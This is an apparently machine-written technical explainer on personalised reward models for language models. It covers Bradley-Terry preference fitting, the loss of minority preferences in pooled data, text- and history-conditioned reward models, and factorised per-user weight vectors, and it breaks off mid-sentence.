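# Personalised reward models for language models: separating what a user prefers from how text is generated

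## What a personalised reward model is

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It learns from its training text which words tend to follow which, but this is different from learning what the person asking a question would like to read. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, and developers train it so that its scores agree with choices people have made between responses. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score for every user, while a personalised reward model also takes in information about the user, so the same response can score high for one person and low for another.

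### Learning a score from choices

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI work that produced the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The training set covered 33,000 prompts. To build the reward model, they took a language model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number.

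To get from "this one is better" to a number, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, with $r$ for the reward, the chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

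The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they turned down. Only the gap enters the formula, so the absolute level of the reward carries no meaning. Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by convention, shifting all scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero.

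The best-known use of the finished score is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes the process as follows. The language model generates many responses, the reward model ranks them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make the better ones more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty, $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, for drifting away from the starting model, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Without it, the language model tends to produce odd text that scores well but reads badly.

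RLHF permanently changes the language model to fit the preference. Two other methods leave the language model frozen, and this report calls that frozen model the base model. In best-of-N, the base model writes N responses and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. Reward-guided decoding uses the reward during generation, choosing each next token by combining the base model's probability with a reward for that token, so it needs scores for unfinished text as well as whole responses. Both methods can change what the user reads by changing only the reward.

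### One score for people who disagree

Suppose 100 users see the same prompt with a short answer and a long one. Sixty prefer the short answer and forty the long one, and none of them is in any doubt. Write $d$ for the reward of the short answer minus the reward of the long one. The average loss is

$$L(d) = -0.6 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.4 \ln \sigma(-d).$$

Its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, so the fitted gap is $d = \ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$. This gap matches the crowd's 60/40 split exactly, but it predicts the wrong preference for all 40 people who wanted the long answer. Reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the user's preferred response higher, is therefore 60%, and no shared reward can do better on this pair. Asking a million more people from the same population would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

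Even a mild preference, with a gap of 0.41, can strongly affect the generated text. Best-of-N gives every user the short answer because it selects whichever answer scores higher. RLHF is nearly as extreme. The best solution to the penalised training problem multiplies the starting model's odds of short against long by $e^{d/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that writes either answer equally often, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so a 60/40 split among users becomes a 98/2 split in the text.

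The fitted model also cannot distinguish this population from one in which all 100 people are nearly indifferent and each picks the short answer six times in ten, because both produce the same pooled comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. The Bradley-Terry fit in effect assumes one agreed ranking and treats differences between users as noise around it, although *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes those differences as real.

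Pooling people's comparisons also loses how strongly each person prefers an answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but never reaches the reward model. The plainest example is who the person is. They proved that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pooled data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders each option by its average chance of beating the others. Borda count ignores how much better one option is than another. If the long answer were worth five units to each of the 40 and the short answer one unit to each of the 60, the long answer would have the greater total benefit, 200 units to 60, but the short answer would still win the comparisons 60 to 40.

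Their hypothetical example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college. The same thing could happen even with good data and careful annotators.

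### How much people really disagree

Annotators often disagree about which response is better, and not only because they make mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the reasons for disagreement in two datasets where several annotators had judged each pair of responses. After they set aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators still disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Among the disagreements they examined by hand, the most common cause was length, as in the short-or-long example. Verbosity played a part in 38% of these cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.

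They then checked whether the scores from standard reward models reflect the disagreement, and found that they barely do. One model, trained on HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings aggregated by majority vote, scored two responses an average of 1.57 apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

Personalisation would not resolve all of these disagreements. In about a fifth of cases, the prompt was ambiguous and the two responses interpreted it differently, so a clarifying question would help more than knowledge of the user. In another 14% to 24%, one response contained an error that some annotators presumably missed or forgave.

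*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared individual users' rankings of language models with the ranking from everybody's votes. It used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, and fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of the 115 users (out of 13,383) who had voted at least 25 times. The average rank correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For 66 of the 115 users (57%), it was below 0.1.

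Individual rankings probably do differ from the aggregate, but by much less than the average correlation of 0.04 suggests. When the same researchers ranked the models from the same votes with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, the average correlation was 0.43. They take the difference as a sign that the Bradley-Terry fit is more sensitive to individual taste, but sampling noise seems at least as likely an explanation. A user with 25 votes has tried at most 25 of the 190 possible pairings of the 20 language models. With so few votes, a single result can move a model from the top of a Bradley-Terry ranking to the bottom, and this noise pulls every correlation towards zero whatever the user's tastes are. Some of the variation does look systematic, since a predictor built on each user's topics and writing style had 12% lower error than the average ranking, though on only 18 held-out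 users.

There is also evidence that people's preferences overlap. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, against 72.4% on the groups in training. One company recruited and instructed these contractors for the same job, so they don't represent people in general, but much of what makes a response good is clearly shared. A personalised reward has to keep that shared part and add to it.

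### Adding the user to the score

The repair is to give the reward one more input. Where the ordinary reward is $r(x, y)$, the personalised reward is

$$r(u, x, y),$$

with $u$ for the preference profile: whatever the reward model is told about a user or group, such as a description, a record of past choices, an identifier or a set of weights. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, define the reward in this way and state the goal as finding, for each user, the way of responding that earns the highest expected reward from that user. The Bradley-Terry rule stays as it was, with $r(u,x,y_1) - r(u,x,y_2)$ for the gap. In the example above, the gap can now be large and positive for the 60 and large and negative for the 40, and the contradiction in the data disappears.

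In a personalised reward model, the response's effect on the reward has to depend on the user's profile. If the reward were a sum $a(u) + b(x,y)$, the term $a(u)$ would cancel whenever two responses were compared for the same user, and every user would get the same ranking. A reward model can therefore take a profile as input without the profile affecting its rankings.

Papers use the word "personalisation" for at least three different problems, and the differences decide what a good result is worth.

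**Weights over known dimensions.** The researcher chooses some qualities in advance, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and scores every response on each. A list of weights $w$ represents each user, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this set-up through earlier work. Suppose one response scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.1 on humour, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prefers the first, by 0.73 to 0.54, while a user with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 prefers the second, by 0.74 to 0.38. This is the simplest version of the problem because the hard part, finding out what people care about, is done before training begins.

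A **group profile** represents a community, a demographic category or a cluster that the method finds. *MiCRo* (2025) models the population as a mixture of K subgroups, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward, and lets the share of each subgroup depend on the context. The 60/40 example would need two subgroups. Pooling people gives each reward more data to learn from, but the reward still poorly fits members whose tastes are unusual for their group, just as a single reward poorly fits the minority in the 60/40 example.

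**Some users are known only from a few choices.** The only data are comparisons linked to each user, without named dimensions and without a self-description or an obvious group. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is a main source of such data. It has 1,500 participants, 8,011 conversations with language models and 68,371 rated responses, or about 46 per participant, and links each rating to the person who gave it. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) handles the shortage of data by learning a set of base reward functions that all users share, so a new user's few choices only have to determine the weight of each function. The result is again a list of weights, but the functions are learned in training and need not correspond to anything with a name.

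The claim that a method handles "unseen preferences" means something different in each case. With known dimensions, it often means handling a new mix of qualities that were already in the reward model's training data, such as more humour and less caution. It can also mean handling a quality or a person missing from the training data, which is much harder.

### Why the preference has to be a small input

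The simplest form of personalisation would be to train a separate language model for each user, using RLHF on that user's choices. Storage alone makes this unattractive. A model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a million users would need 16 million gigabytes. Each model would also have to be trained, and trained again whenever its user's tastes changed. Chen and colleagues give the time and computation needed to optimise a language model for many preferences as their main reason for seeking another approach.

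Data are as scarce as computing power. Xie and colleagues note that a single user rarely gives enough feedback for a system to learn much from it alone. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a single shared reward model, whereas a PRISM participant supplied a few dozen ratings. The system therefore has to learn nearly everything about good writing, and about what people want in general, from other people's data, and the individual's feedback determines only a small part of what it learns.

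In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system along these lines, but with a tuned language model and no separate reward model. Each user's profile was a short list of learned weights over components shared by all users. The system turned this list into ten artificial tokens and placed them before the prompt, so switching users meant swapping the list. When 530 of the original PRISM participants returned to judge the results, they preferred this model to a generic one, but it was only marginally better than a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences. A small input for each user is therefore feasible, but it may not carry enough information about the person.

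PAD takes the separation further by keeping the base model frozen and confining the preference to the reward. Switching to a different user changes the preference weights but not the parameters of either model.

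## Reward models that read a written account of the preference

Most reward models start out as language models, so the simplest way to give them information about a user is in words. The profile, for example "This user wants short answers without jargon", goes before the prompt and response in the model's input, and the model uses all three to score the response. Nobody has to choose a list of dimensions first, because any written description can serve as a profile. Users can also read their profile and object to it, which is hard to do when the profile is a list of numbers.

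A written account of the preference, like any other profile, may not change how the reward model ranks responses. Average accuracy can hide this, because people agree often enough that a reward model can beat chance without using the profile.

### Reversing the profile

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, took up this problem early. They use "context" for any added text that helps settle which response is better, whether a principle, a description of the situation or a user profile. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true reward gap between two responses in context $c$, and $\hat\Delta_c$ the gap that the reward model computes when it receives that context. In practice the system often has to guess the context, and the guess $\hat c$ may be wrong. The total error then obeys

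$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term on the right is the error from misreading a correct profile, and the second is the error from having the wrong profile. More detail tends to reduce misreading but make the profile harder to guess. At the extreme, a profile could name the preferred response, which would make scoring trivial, but writing that profile would be as hard as answering the question.

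To measure misreading alone, a test needs pairs of responses where only the profile decides which is better. Suppose someone asks how a mortgage works and gets two answers, one short and one long. In one profile the user prefers brevity, and in the opposite profile the user prefers full detail. The scores below are invented, and the last column applies the Bradley-Terry rule to the gap in scores.

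| Reward model | Profile | Short answer | Long answer | Gap | Predicted chance of choosing short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the profile | Brevity | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Reads the profile | Detail | 0.3 | 1.8 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Ignores the profile | Brevity | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Ignores the profile | Detail | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Reads it weakly | Brevity | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 75% |
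| Reads it weakly | Detail | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 57% |

The model that ignores the profile gets one of the two users wrong. A model that reads the profile weakly is harder to spot, because the profile moves its scores in the right direction but the short answer still wins both times. Its two score gaps average 0.7, which is the part that doesn't depend on the profile. Half their difference, 0.4, is what the profile contributes. The ranking reverses only if the profile's contribution is larger than the part that doesn't depend on it.

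Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote in matched pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two responses and two contexts that favour opposite responses. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context calls for nutritional facts and history, and the other for the economic impact on the food industry. Without a context, every model they tried was right about half the time, because each response is correct in one of the two contexts. When the context was a one-sentence criterion, accuracy rose to 85% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 90% for GPT-4 Turbo. When the context described the user's situation and the model had to infer the preference, accuracy was only 75% for both. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned partly on such pairs reached 98.5% with criteria and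 96.2% with situations, about as accurate as the people who checked the data.

These cases are easy by design because neither response is much better in general. A profile that favours worse responses is a much harder test. The researchers instructed the models to rate poor responses higher, explaining that they were collecting bad examples. A model that followed this instruction would agree with Chatbot Arena voters less than half the time. UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, still agreed with them 72% of the time, compared with 77% without the instruction. The fine-tuned model's agreement fell to 52%. In terms of the mortgage example, training made the profile's contribution large enough to cancel the shared view but not to reverse it.

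Real people's stated preferences also help less than synthetic ones. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's o3 model descriptions that PRISM participants had written of how an AI should behave, and asked it to predict their choices. With the descriptions, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 64.2%. A sincere wish such as "be kind and truthful" may not help a model choose between two polite, accurate answers.

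### Past choices as the profile

Few users write a profile, but many leave a record of choices. The most direct approach is to include that record in the reward model's prompt, with each earlier question followed by the two responses and a label for the one the user chose. Developers then train the reward model to score new responses using this record.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, ran a reversal test on this design. They put four past choices in the prompt, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of them without changing the responses. They kept only swaps after which any simulated user consistent with the new labels would prefer the other target response, so a model that interpreted the labels correctly should have changed its prediction every time. On average, only 14% of the predictions that were correct before the swap changed.

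The record had some effect on the models' predictions. On one dataset, adding it raised accuracy on the training pairs from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on the test pairs was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising which questions the user had asked before, though memorising the training examples would produce the same pattern. Telling the model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help, since the share of changed predictions rose from 7% to 9% on one dataset but fell from 21% to 8% on another.

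Their remedy uses each past choice to make a small change to some of the reward model's weights, instead of supplying the labels as text. The change adds a term for the chosen response and subtracts one for the rejected response. Swapping all the labels therefore reverses the sign of the change and of the profile's contribution to the gap (they prove this for a simplified model with a single block). The ranking reverses only when that contribution exceeds the shared view, and in their experiments 78% of predictions changed. These results all come from models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Larger models follow written criteria better, as the pineapple experiment showed, and may also be better at reading labels.

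### Summaries and personas

A short description of a user is easier to read than many old conversations, provided it contains the right information. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents PLUS, a method that trains a model to write this description. The summariser, a language model with 3 billion parameters, reads a user's past conversations, with or without labelled choices, and writes a few sentences about the user. A reward model uses that summary to score responses, and learns from the user's recorded choices in the usual way.

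There are no correct summaries to train on, so the summariser learns by trial and error. It writes a summary, which the reward model uses to score the two responses in one of the user's past choices. The summariser's reward is $\log\sigma$ of the gap between the chosen response's score and the rejected one's. A gap of 2 in favour of the chosen response gives a reward of −0.13, while a gap of 1 in the wrong direction gives −1.31. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then makes higher-reward summaries more likely. Training alternates between the two models, so the summariser keeps adjusting to what the reward model can use.

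A toy dataset in which half the users like to talk about cats and half about dogs shows why the summariser needs training. Before training, it wrote, for example, that the user prefers short, factual information. After training, it wrote that the user wanted to know about cats and not dogs.

Nam and colleagues also simulated users who care about either helpfulness or honesty, using AI-generated ratings from the UltraFeedback dataset. With a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters, PLUS reached 69.4% accuracy on new conversations, compared with 59.6% using raw past choices and 58.1% with no profile. A reward model given the true preference as a sentence scored 69.1%, so the summaries worked about as well on this task. Summaries by GPT-4o, a much stronger model not trained for this task, gave only 59.3%, even with a larger reward model. When users differed over four qualities instead of two,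 PLUS reached 62.1%, well below the 70.6% achieved with the true preference. The advantage was small with real people. For PRISM participants whose other conversations were in the training data, accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 59.8% with no profile, and accuracy was poor for participants outside the training data.

The 11-point gain on UltraFeedback may be hard to reproduce. When Wang and colleagues ran PLUS on their own version of the helpfulness-or-honesty task, with a reward model of the same size, it reached 51.8%, less than two points above a model with no profile. Their version is not identical to the original, since the model with no profile also scored eight points lower on it, and four past choices give a summariser little information. But Nam and colleagues themselves warn that training two models against each other can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

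*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) writes the profile without changing any model's weights. It uses an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to say which of two responses the user would prefer. The method typically starts with 5 to 15 of the user's past choices. The judge guesses the user's choice in each pair and explains its guess, and the method discards the explanations for wrong guesses. It does this with ten random selections of the past choices and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the judge predict choices held back for checking. One call to the language model turns these explanations into a persona, a paragraph about what the user seems to value. The method then adds the persona to the prompt and searches in the same way for the most informative past choices to include with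 it as examples. Across users, the researchers optimise only the wording of the instruction for writing personas.

The filter is the weak point because, with two responses to choose from, a guess made for the wrong reason is right half the time, and a handful of held-back choices can't reliably separate a true explanation from a lucky one. Ryan and colleagues' results suggest that the persona often does little to improve accuracy. They tested it on PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark they made from the choices of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. It keeps only pairs on which five LLM judges tended to disagree, so a judge that knows nothing about the user scores near 50%. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the persona alone lowered accuracy on the Chatbot Arena pairs from 56.7% to 53.7%. Examples alone raised it to 62.0%, and adding the persona to the examples made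 no difference to accuracy. A persona raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.4%, although the margin of error was about four points either way.

### A checklist for each query

A persona describes someone in general, so the judge still has to work out what it implies for the question at hand. *P-CHECK* (Seo and Lee, 2026) tested whether judges can do this. Four language models saw a user's history and a new query, then chose between a checklist that explained the user's actual choice and one that explained the opposite choice. They picked the right checklist 50% to 53% of the time, which is about chance. When the models were given a correct checklist, their accuracy in predicting the user's choices rose from 52–57% to 81–87%. A persona written with access to the user's labelled choices raised it to only 66–69%.

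Those checklists came from other labelled choices by the same user on the same query, so they nearly reveal the correct answer. The 87% is therefore an upper bound that a deployed system is unlikely to reach. It still shows that writing the right criteria is harder than applying them.

P-Check therefore trains a model with 3 billion parameters to write the criteria. The model takes a short summary of the user's history and the new query, and writes a checklist of criteria, each labelled essential, important or optional. An LLM judge, which needs no further training, scores the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion. The reward is the sum of these scores, each weighted by a number assigned to its label.

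For training data, GPT-4o-mini looks at pairs where the user's choice is known and writes criteria that the chosen response meets and the rejected one fails. Many of these criteria describe plain quality and say nothing about the user. To find the personal ones, Seo and Lee generate further responses to the same query for three users with very different tastes, and add them to the rejected response as a comparison group. Let $C$ be the chosen response's total score on the checklist and $N$ the average total of the comparison group. The weight of criterion $k$ depends on how far the ratio rises when that criterion is left out:

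$$\text{saliency}(k) = \frac{N_{-k}}{C_{-k}} - \frac{N}{C}.$$

Suppose the mortgage checklist for the user who likes brevity has three items: short, free of jargon, and correct. The chosen answer scores 9, 8 and 8, and the comparison group averages 3, 7 and 8. The full ratio is 18/25, or 0.72. Without "short" it rises to 15/16, or 0.94, so "short" gets a saliency of 0.22. Without "correct" it drops to 10/17, or 0.59, and the method sets the negative difference to zero. "Correct" gets no weight because all the answers were correct. Saliency measures how well a criterion separates this user from others, not how much the user cares about it. A checklist writer that learns from these weights might treat a factual error as a minor fault.

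On PRISM participants who were not in the training data but came from the same pool, P-Check raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 52.8% to 65.1%, or to 60.0% without the saliency weights. With a 3-billion-parameter judge it scored 60.9%, slightly below the 61.4% of a fine-tuned reward model that used SynthesizeMe prompts, so P-Check's advantage seems to depend on a capable judge. Seo and Lee also note two limitations: some preferences, such as a liking for a certain tone or pace, are hard to put into a list, and any mistake in a criterion carries over directly into the reward.

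### A judge that writes its criteria before scoring

P-GenRM, from a team at Alibaba, generates the persona, the criteria and the scores in a single text. Its input is the new query, the candidate responses, a random sample of the user's past choices and any wishes about style or tone that the user has stated. The generated text, which Zhang and colleagues call an evaluation chain, begins with a persona suited to the current situation, since the same person may want a short answer while driving and a fuller one at home. The model then derives weighted criteria from the persona, assesses each response against them and ends with a score for each response, which a simple program extracts.

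Training has three stages. In the first, o3 writes evaluation chains from users' past choices and explicit wishes, the researchers discard the failures, and a Llama model learns to imitate the rest. The second stage uses reinforcement learning and takes the explicit wishes away. The model has to infer them from a limited number of past choices, and each chain it writes earns the reward

$$R = 0.5\,P + 1.0\,O.$$

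Here $O$ is 1 if the chain gives the user's chosen response the higher score and 0 otherwise. $P$, between 0 and 1, is another language model's rating of how well the chain covers the wishes the user stated, or synthetic ones if there are none. A chain that ranks the pair correctly and covers 60% of the wishes earns 1.3, while one that ranks it wrongly but covers all of them earns 0.5. The third stage drops $P$ and trains on a growing share of difficult pairs. On the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, accuracy rose from 52.0% before training to 57.1% after the first stage, 63.8% after the second and 65.3% after the third.

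A single chain may rest on a bad guess about the user, so P-GenRM can also pool several judgments. This takes some preparation. The researchers turn the preference analyses of known users into vectors and sort them into 50 clusters, each with a central point that they call a prototype. They then adjust the prototypes so that they help to predict which responses the members chose. When a user sends a query, the system does the following:

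1. It writes $m$ separate evaluation chains from the user's own history and scores the responses with each.
2. It finds the nearest prototype and, with its help, the $n$ users whose preferences are most similar.
3. It scores the same responses again as if for each of those $n$ people, using their histories and preference analyses.
4. It adds the two averages:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i(y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j(y).$$

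The similar users together count as much as the user does, however many chains each side contributes. Suppose the chains for the brevity user average 7.5 for the short mortgage answer and 6.0 for the long one, while those for the similar users average 5.5 and 7.5. The totals are 13.0 and 13.5, so the long answer wins even though the user prefers the short one. This may have happened to some extent in the experiments. Accuracy was highest with 16 chains for the user and 8 similar users, but with 16 similar users it fell below that of a single chain. Each side's weight had not changed, so accuracy probably fell because the additional people were less similar to the user.

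Zhang and colleagues also compared several designs on the same benchmark. The results below are for Llama models with 8 billion parameters. The test users were new people from the same two datasets as the training users.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no profile | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| LLM judge with raw past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
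| Reward model trained on everyone's choices, no profile | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Trained reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one chain | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 chains and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

Training a reward model on everyone's pooled choices, with no information about the individual user, adds about 11 points on both datasets. P-GenRM with one chain adds another 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. Some of this extra gain may come from reasoning at length before scoring, which the ordinary reward model can't do.

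Stronger evidence that P-GenRM uses the profile comes from a run in which it scored responses using only the histories of eight similar users, not the user's own. Accuracy dropped to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, even though averaging eight judgments should have reduced the noise. A model that ignored the history would have been equally accurate with anyone's. However, substituting a similar person's history is a smaller change than reversing the user's own, so the run doesn't show how often P-GenRM's ranking would change to match if a user's preference were reversed.

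## Reward models that give each user a vector of weights

A profile written in words can affect the score only through the language model that reads it, and the model may misread it or ignore it. Another family of reward models describes the user with a short list of numbers and uses a fixed formula to apply them. For user $u$, the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

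All users share a neural network $\phi$ that turns each response into $K$ numbers, called features. Only the preference weights $w_u$ are specific to each user. In older weighted-sum methods, a researcher had to pick the features, but here the network learns them from people's choices.

Three teams published this factorised reward at about the same time. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much data it needs. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) calls its version PReF and works on choosing good questions for new users. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) restricts each user's weights to non-negative values that sum to 1.

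The difference in features between two responses is $\Delta = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$, and the reward gap is $w_u \cdot \Delta$, so reversing the sign of $w_u$ reverses every ranking. If weights could be negative and a user swapped the labels on all their past choices, the fit would return exactly $-w_u$ and every prediction would change. Wang and colleagues found that models that read past choices as text rarely change their predictions when the labels are swapped. The formula doesn't guarantee correct predictions, and training can still produce nearly the same weights for every user.

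### Fitting the weights of a new user

Suppose a trained model has two features, one that rises with brevity and one that rises with warmth. (Learned features don't come with names, but naming them makes the example easier to follow.) A new user makes four choices. For each choice, the table gives the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one.

| Comparison | Brevity | Warmth | The user chose the response that was |
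|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | much shorter, slightly colder |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | shorter and warmer |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | longer, much warmer |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | shorter, slightly colder |

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, choice $j$ has probability $\sigma(w \cdot \Delta_j)$. With the features fixed, finding $w$ is ordinary logistic regression, which has no false optima for the search to get stuck in. But four choices leave a lot open. They fit any $w$ in which brevity has a positive weight and warmth has between half that weight and all of it. Multiplying such a $w$ by ten makes the recorded choices even more probable, so the fit would run off to infinity. Shenfeld and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on large weights:

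$$\min_w \; \sum_{j} -\ln\sigma(w\cdot\Delta_j) + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the solution is about $w = (0.74,\ 0.45)$. It ranks all four pairs as the user did, although it gives the third choice a probability of only 54%.

In a fifth pair, one response is 3 units briefer and 2 units colder than the other. The gap is $3 \times 0.74 - 2 \times 0.45 = 1.32$, so the model predicts a 79% probability that the user will choose the shorter response. If that response were 2 units briefer and 3 units colder, the gap would be 0.13 and the probability 53%. A prediction near 50% is appropriate here, because some weight vectors that fit the four choices favour the shorter response and others favour the warmer one.

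### Learning the features from everyone's choices

Training learns the features $\phi$ and the weights $w_u$ together by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, with $w_u\cdot\phi$ as the reward. The data are the usual comparisons, each with an anonymous label for the person who made it, and people don't have to explain their choices. If some people consistently choose short answers and others choose long ones, a feature that tracks length lowers the loss for both groups, with weights of opposite sign.

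The idea comes from recommender systems, which are used to fill in a huge table of users and items with most entries missing. If a few underlying factors explain the whole table, it equals a tall matrix of user weights times a wide matrix of item features. A language model can produce too many texts to give each one a column, so the factorised reward computes the features from the text. Bose and colleagues remove the last layer of an existing reward model, which leaves 4,096 numbers per response, and learn a single matrix that reduces these to a few features. In effect, each user gets a personal last layer that is restricted to a weighted mix of a few shared layers.

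The person labels seem to help only if they are used while the features are being learned. Barreto and colleagues took a reward model trained on pooled choices and fitted a personal last layer to it for each new user. This did no better than the same model without personalisation, while features trained with the labels did much better. Their raters were synthetic, each liking or disliking 13 computed properties such as length or the number of adverbs. Opposite tastes largely cancel out in such a population, perhaps more than they would among real people, so pooled training does little to make the model keep the properties people disagree about.

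The data can never settle how to divide the reward between features and weights. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$w\cdot\phi = (R^{-\top}w)\cdot(R\phi),$$

so a change to the features can always be undone in the weights. The user in the example has the reward $0.74\,\phi_1 + 0.45\,\phi_2$, which is the same as $0.74\,(\phi_1+\phi_2) - 0.29\,\phi_2$. A model with the features "brevity plus warmth" and "warmth" would therefore give this person a weight of −0.29 on warmth, even though they like it. All the scores and predictions would be identical. A single weight is therefore not a reliable description of someone's taste, and weights from one training run mean nothing in another. After retraining the features, a developer has to fit every user again.

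This freedom also makes training unstable. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the choices in a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They use singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a matrix with a few factors, to find starting values for the user weights and response features. Then they refine both together, with a penalty on large user weights. Results varied more between training runs when they left out either step. The penalty doesn't determine what each feature means, because it stays the same when the features are rotated. To interpret the features, the researchers found the directions that explained most of the variation and asked GPT-4 to label the responses at each end. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched traits they had used to simulate the users.

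Shenfeld and colleagues' starting point requires many people to judge the same pairs, but PRISM participants judged responses from their own conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate the participants, which supplied 50 judgements per prompt. As a result, their PRISM features partly describe simulated people. LoRe could use the real choices alone because its features come from text embeddings that already place similar responses close together.

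A model with too few features gives the same weights to people who differ, but one with too many can turn into a separate reward model for each rater. In PReF's PRISM experiment, where each new user supplied 40 choices, accuracy hardly improved beyond six features. Barreto and colleagues needed at least 32 learned features to maintain accuracy as their synthetic raters became more diverse.

### More raters or more choices from each

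Barreto and colleagues also asked how far the loss on the training data can be from the loss over the whole population. Let $m$ raters each judge $n$ pairs, and rescale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed model that takes the user into account, let $L_S$ be its average training loss and $L_D$ its average loss over all users and prompts. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

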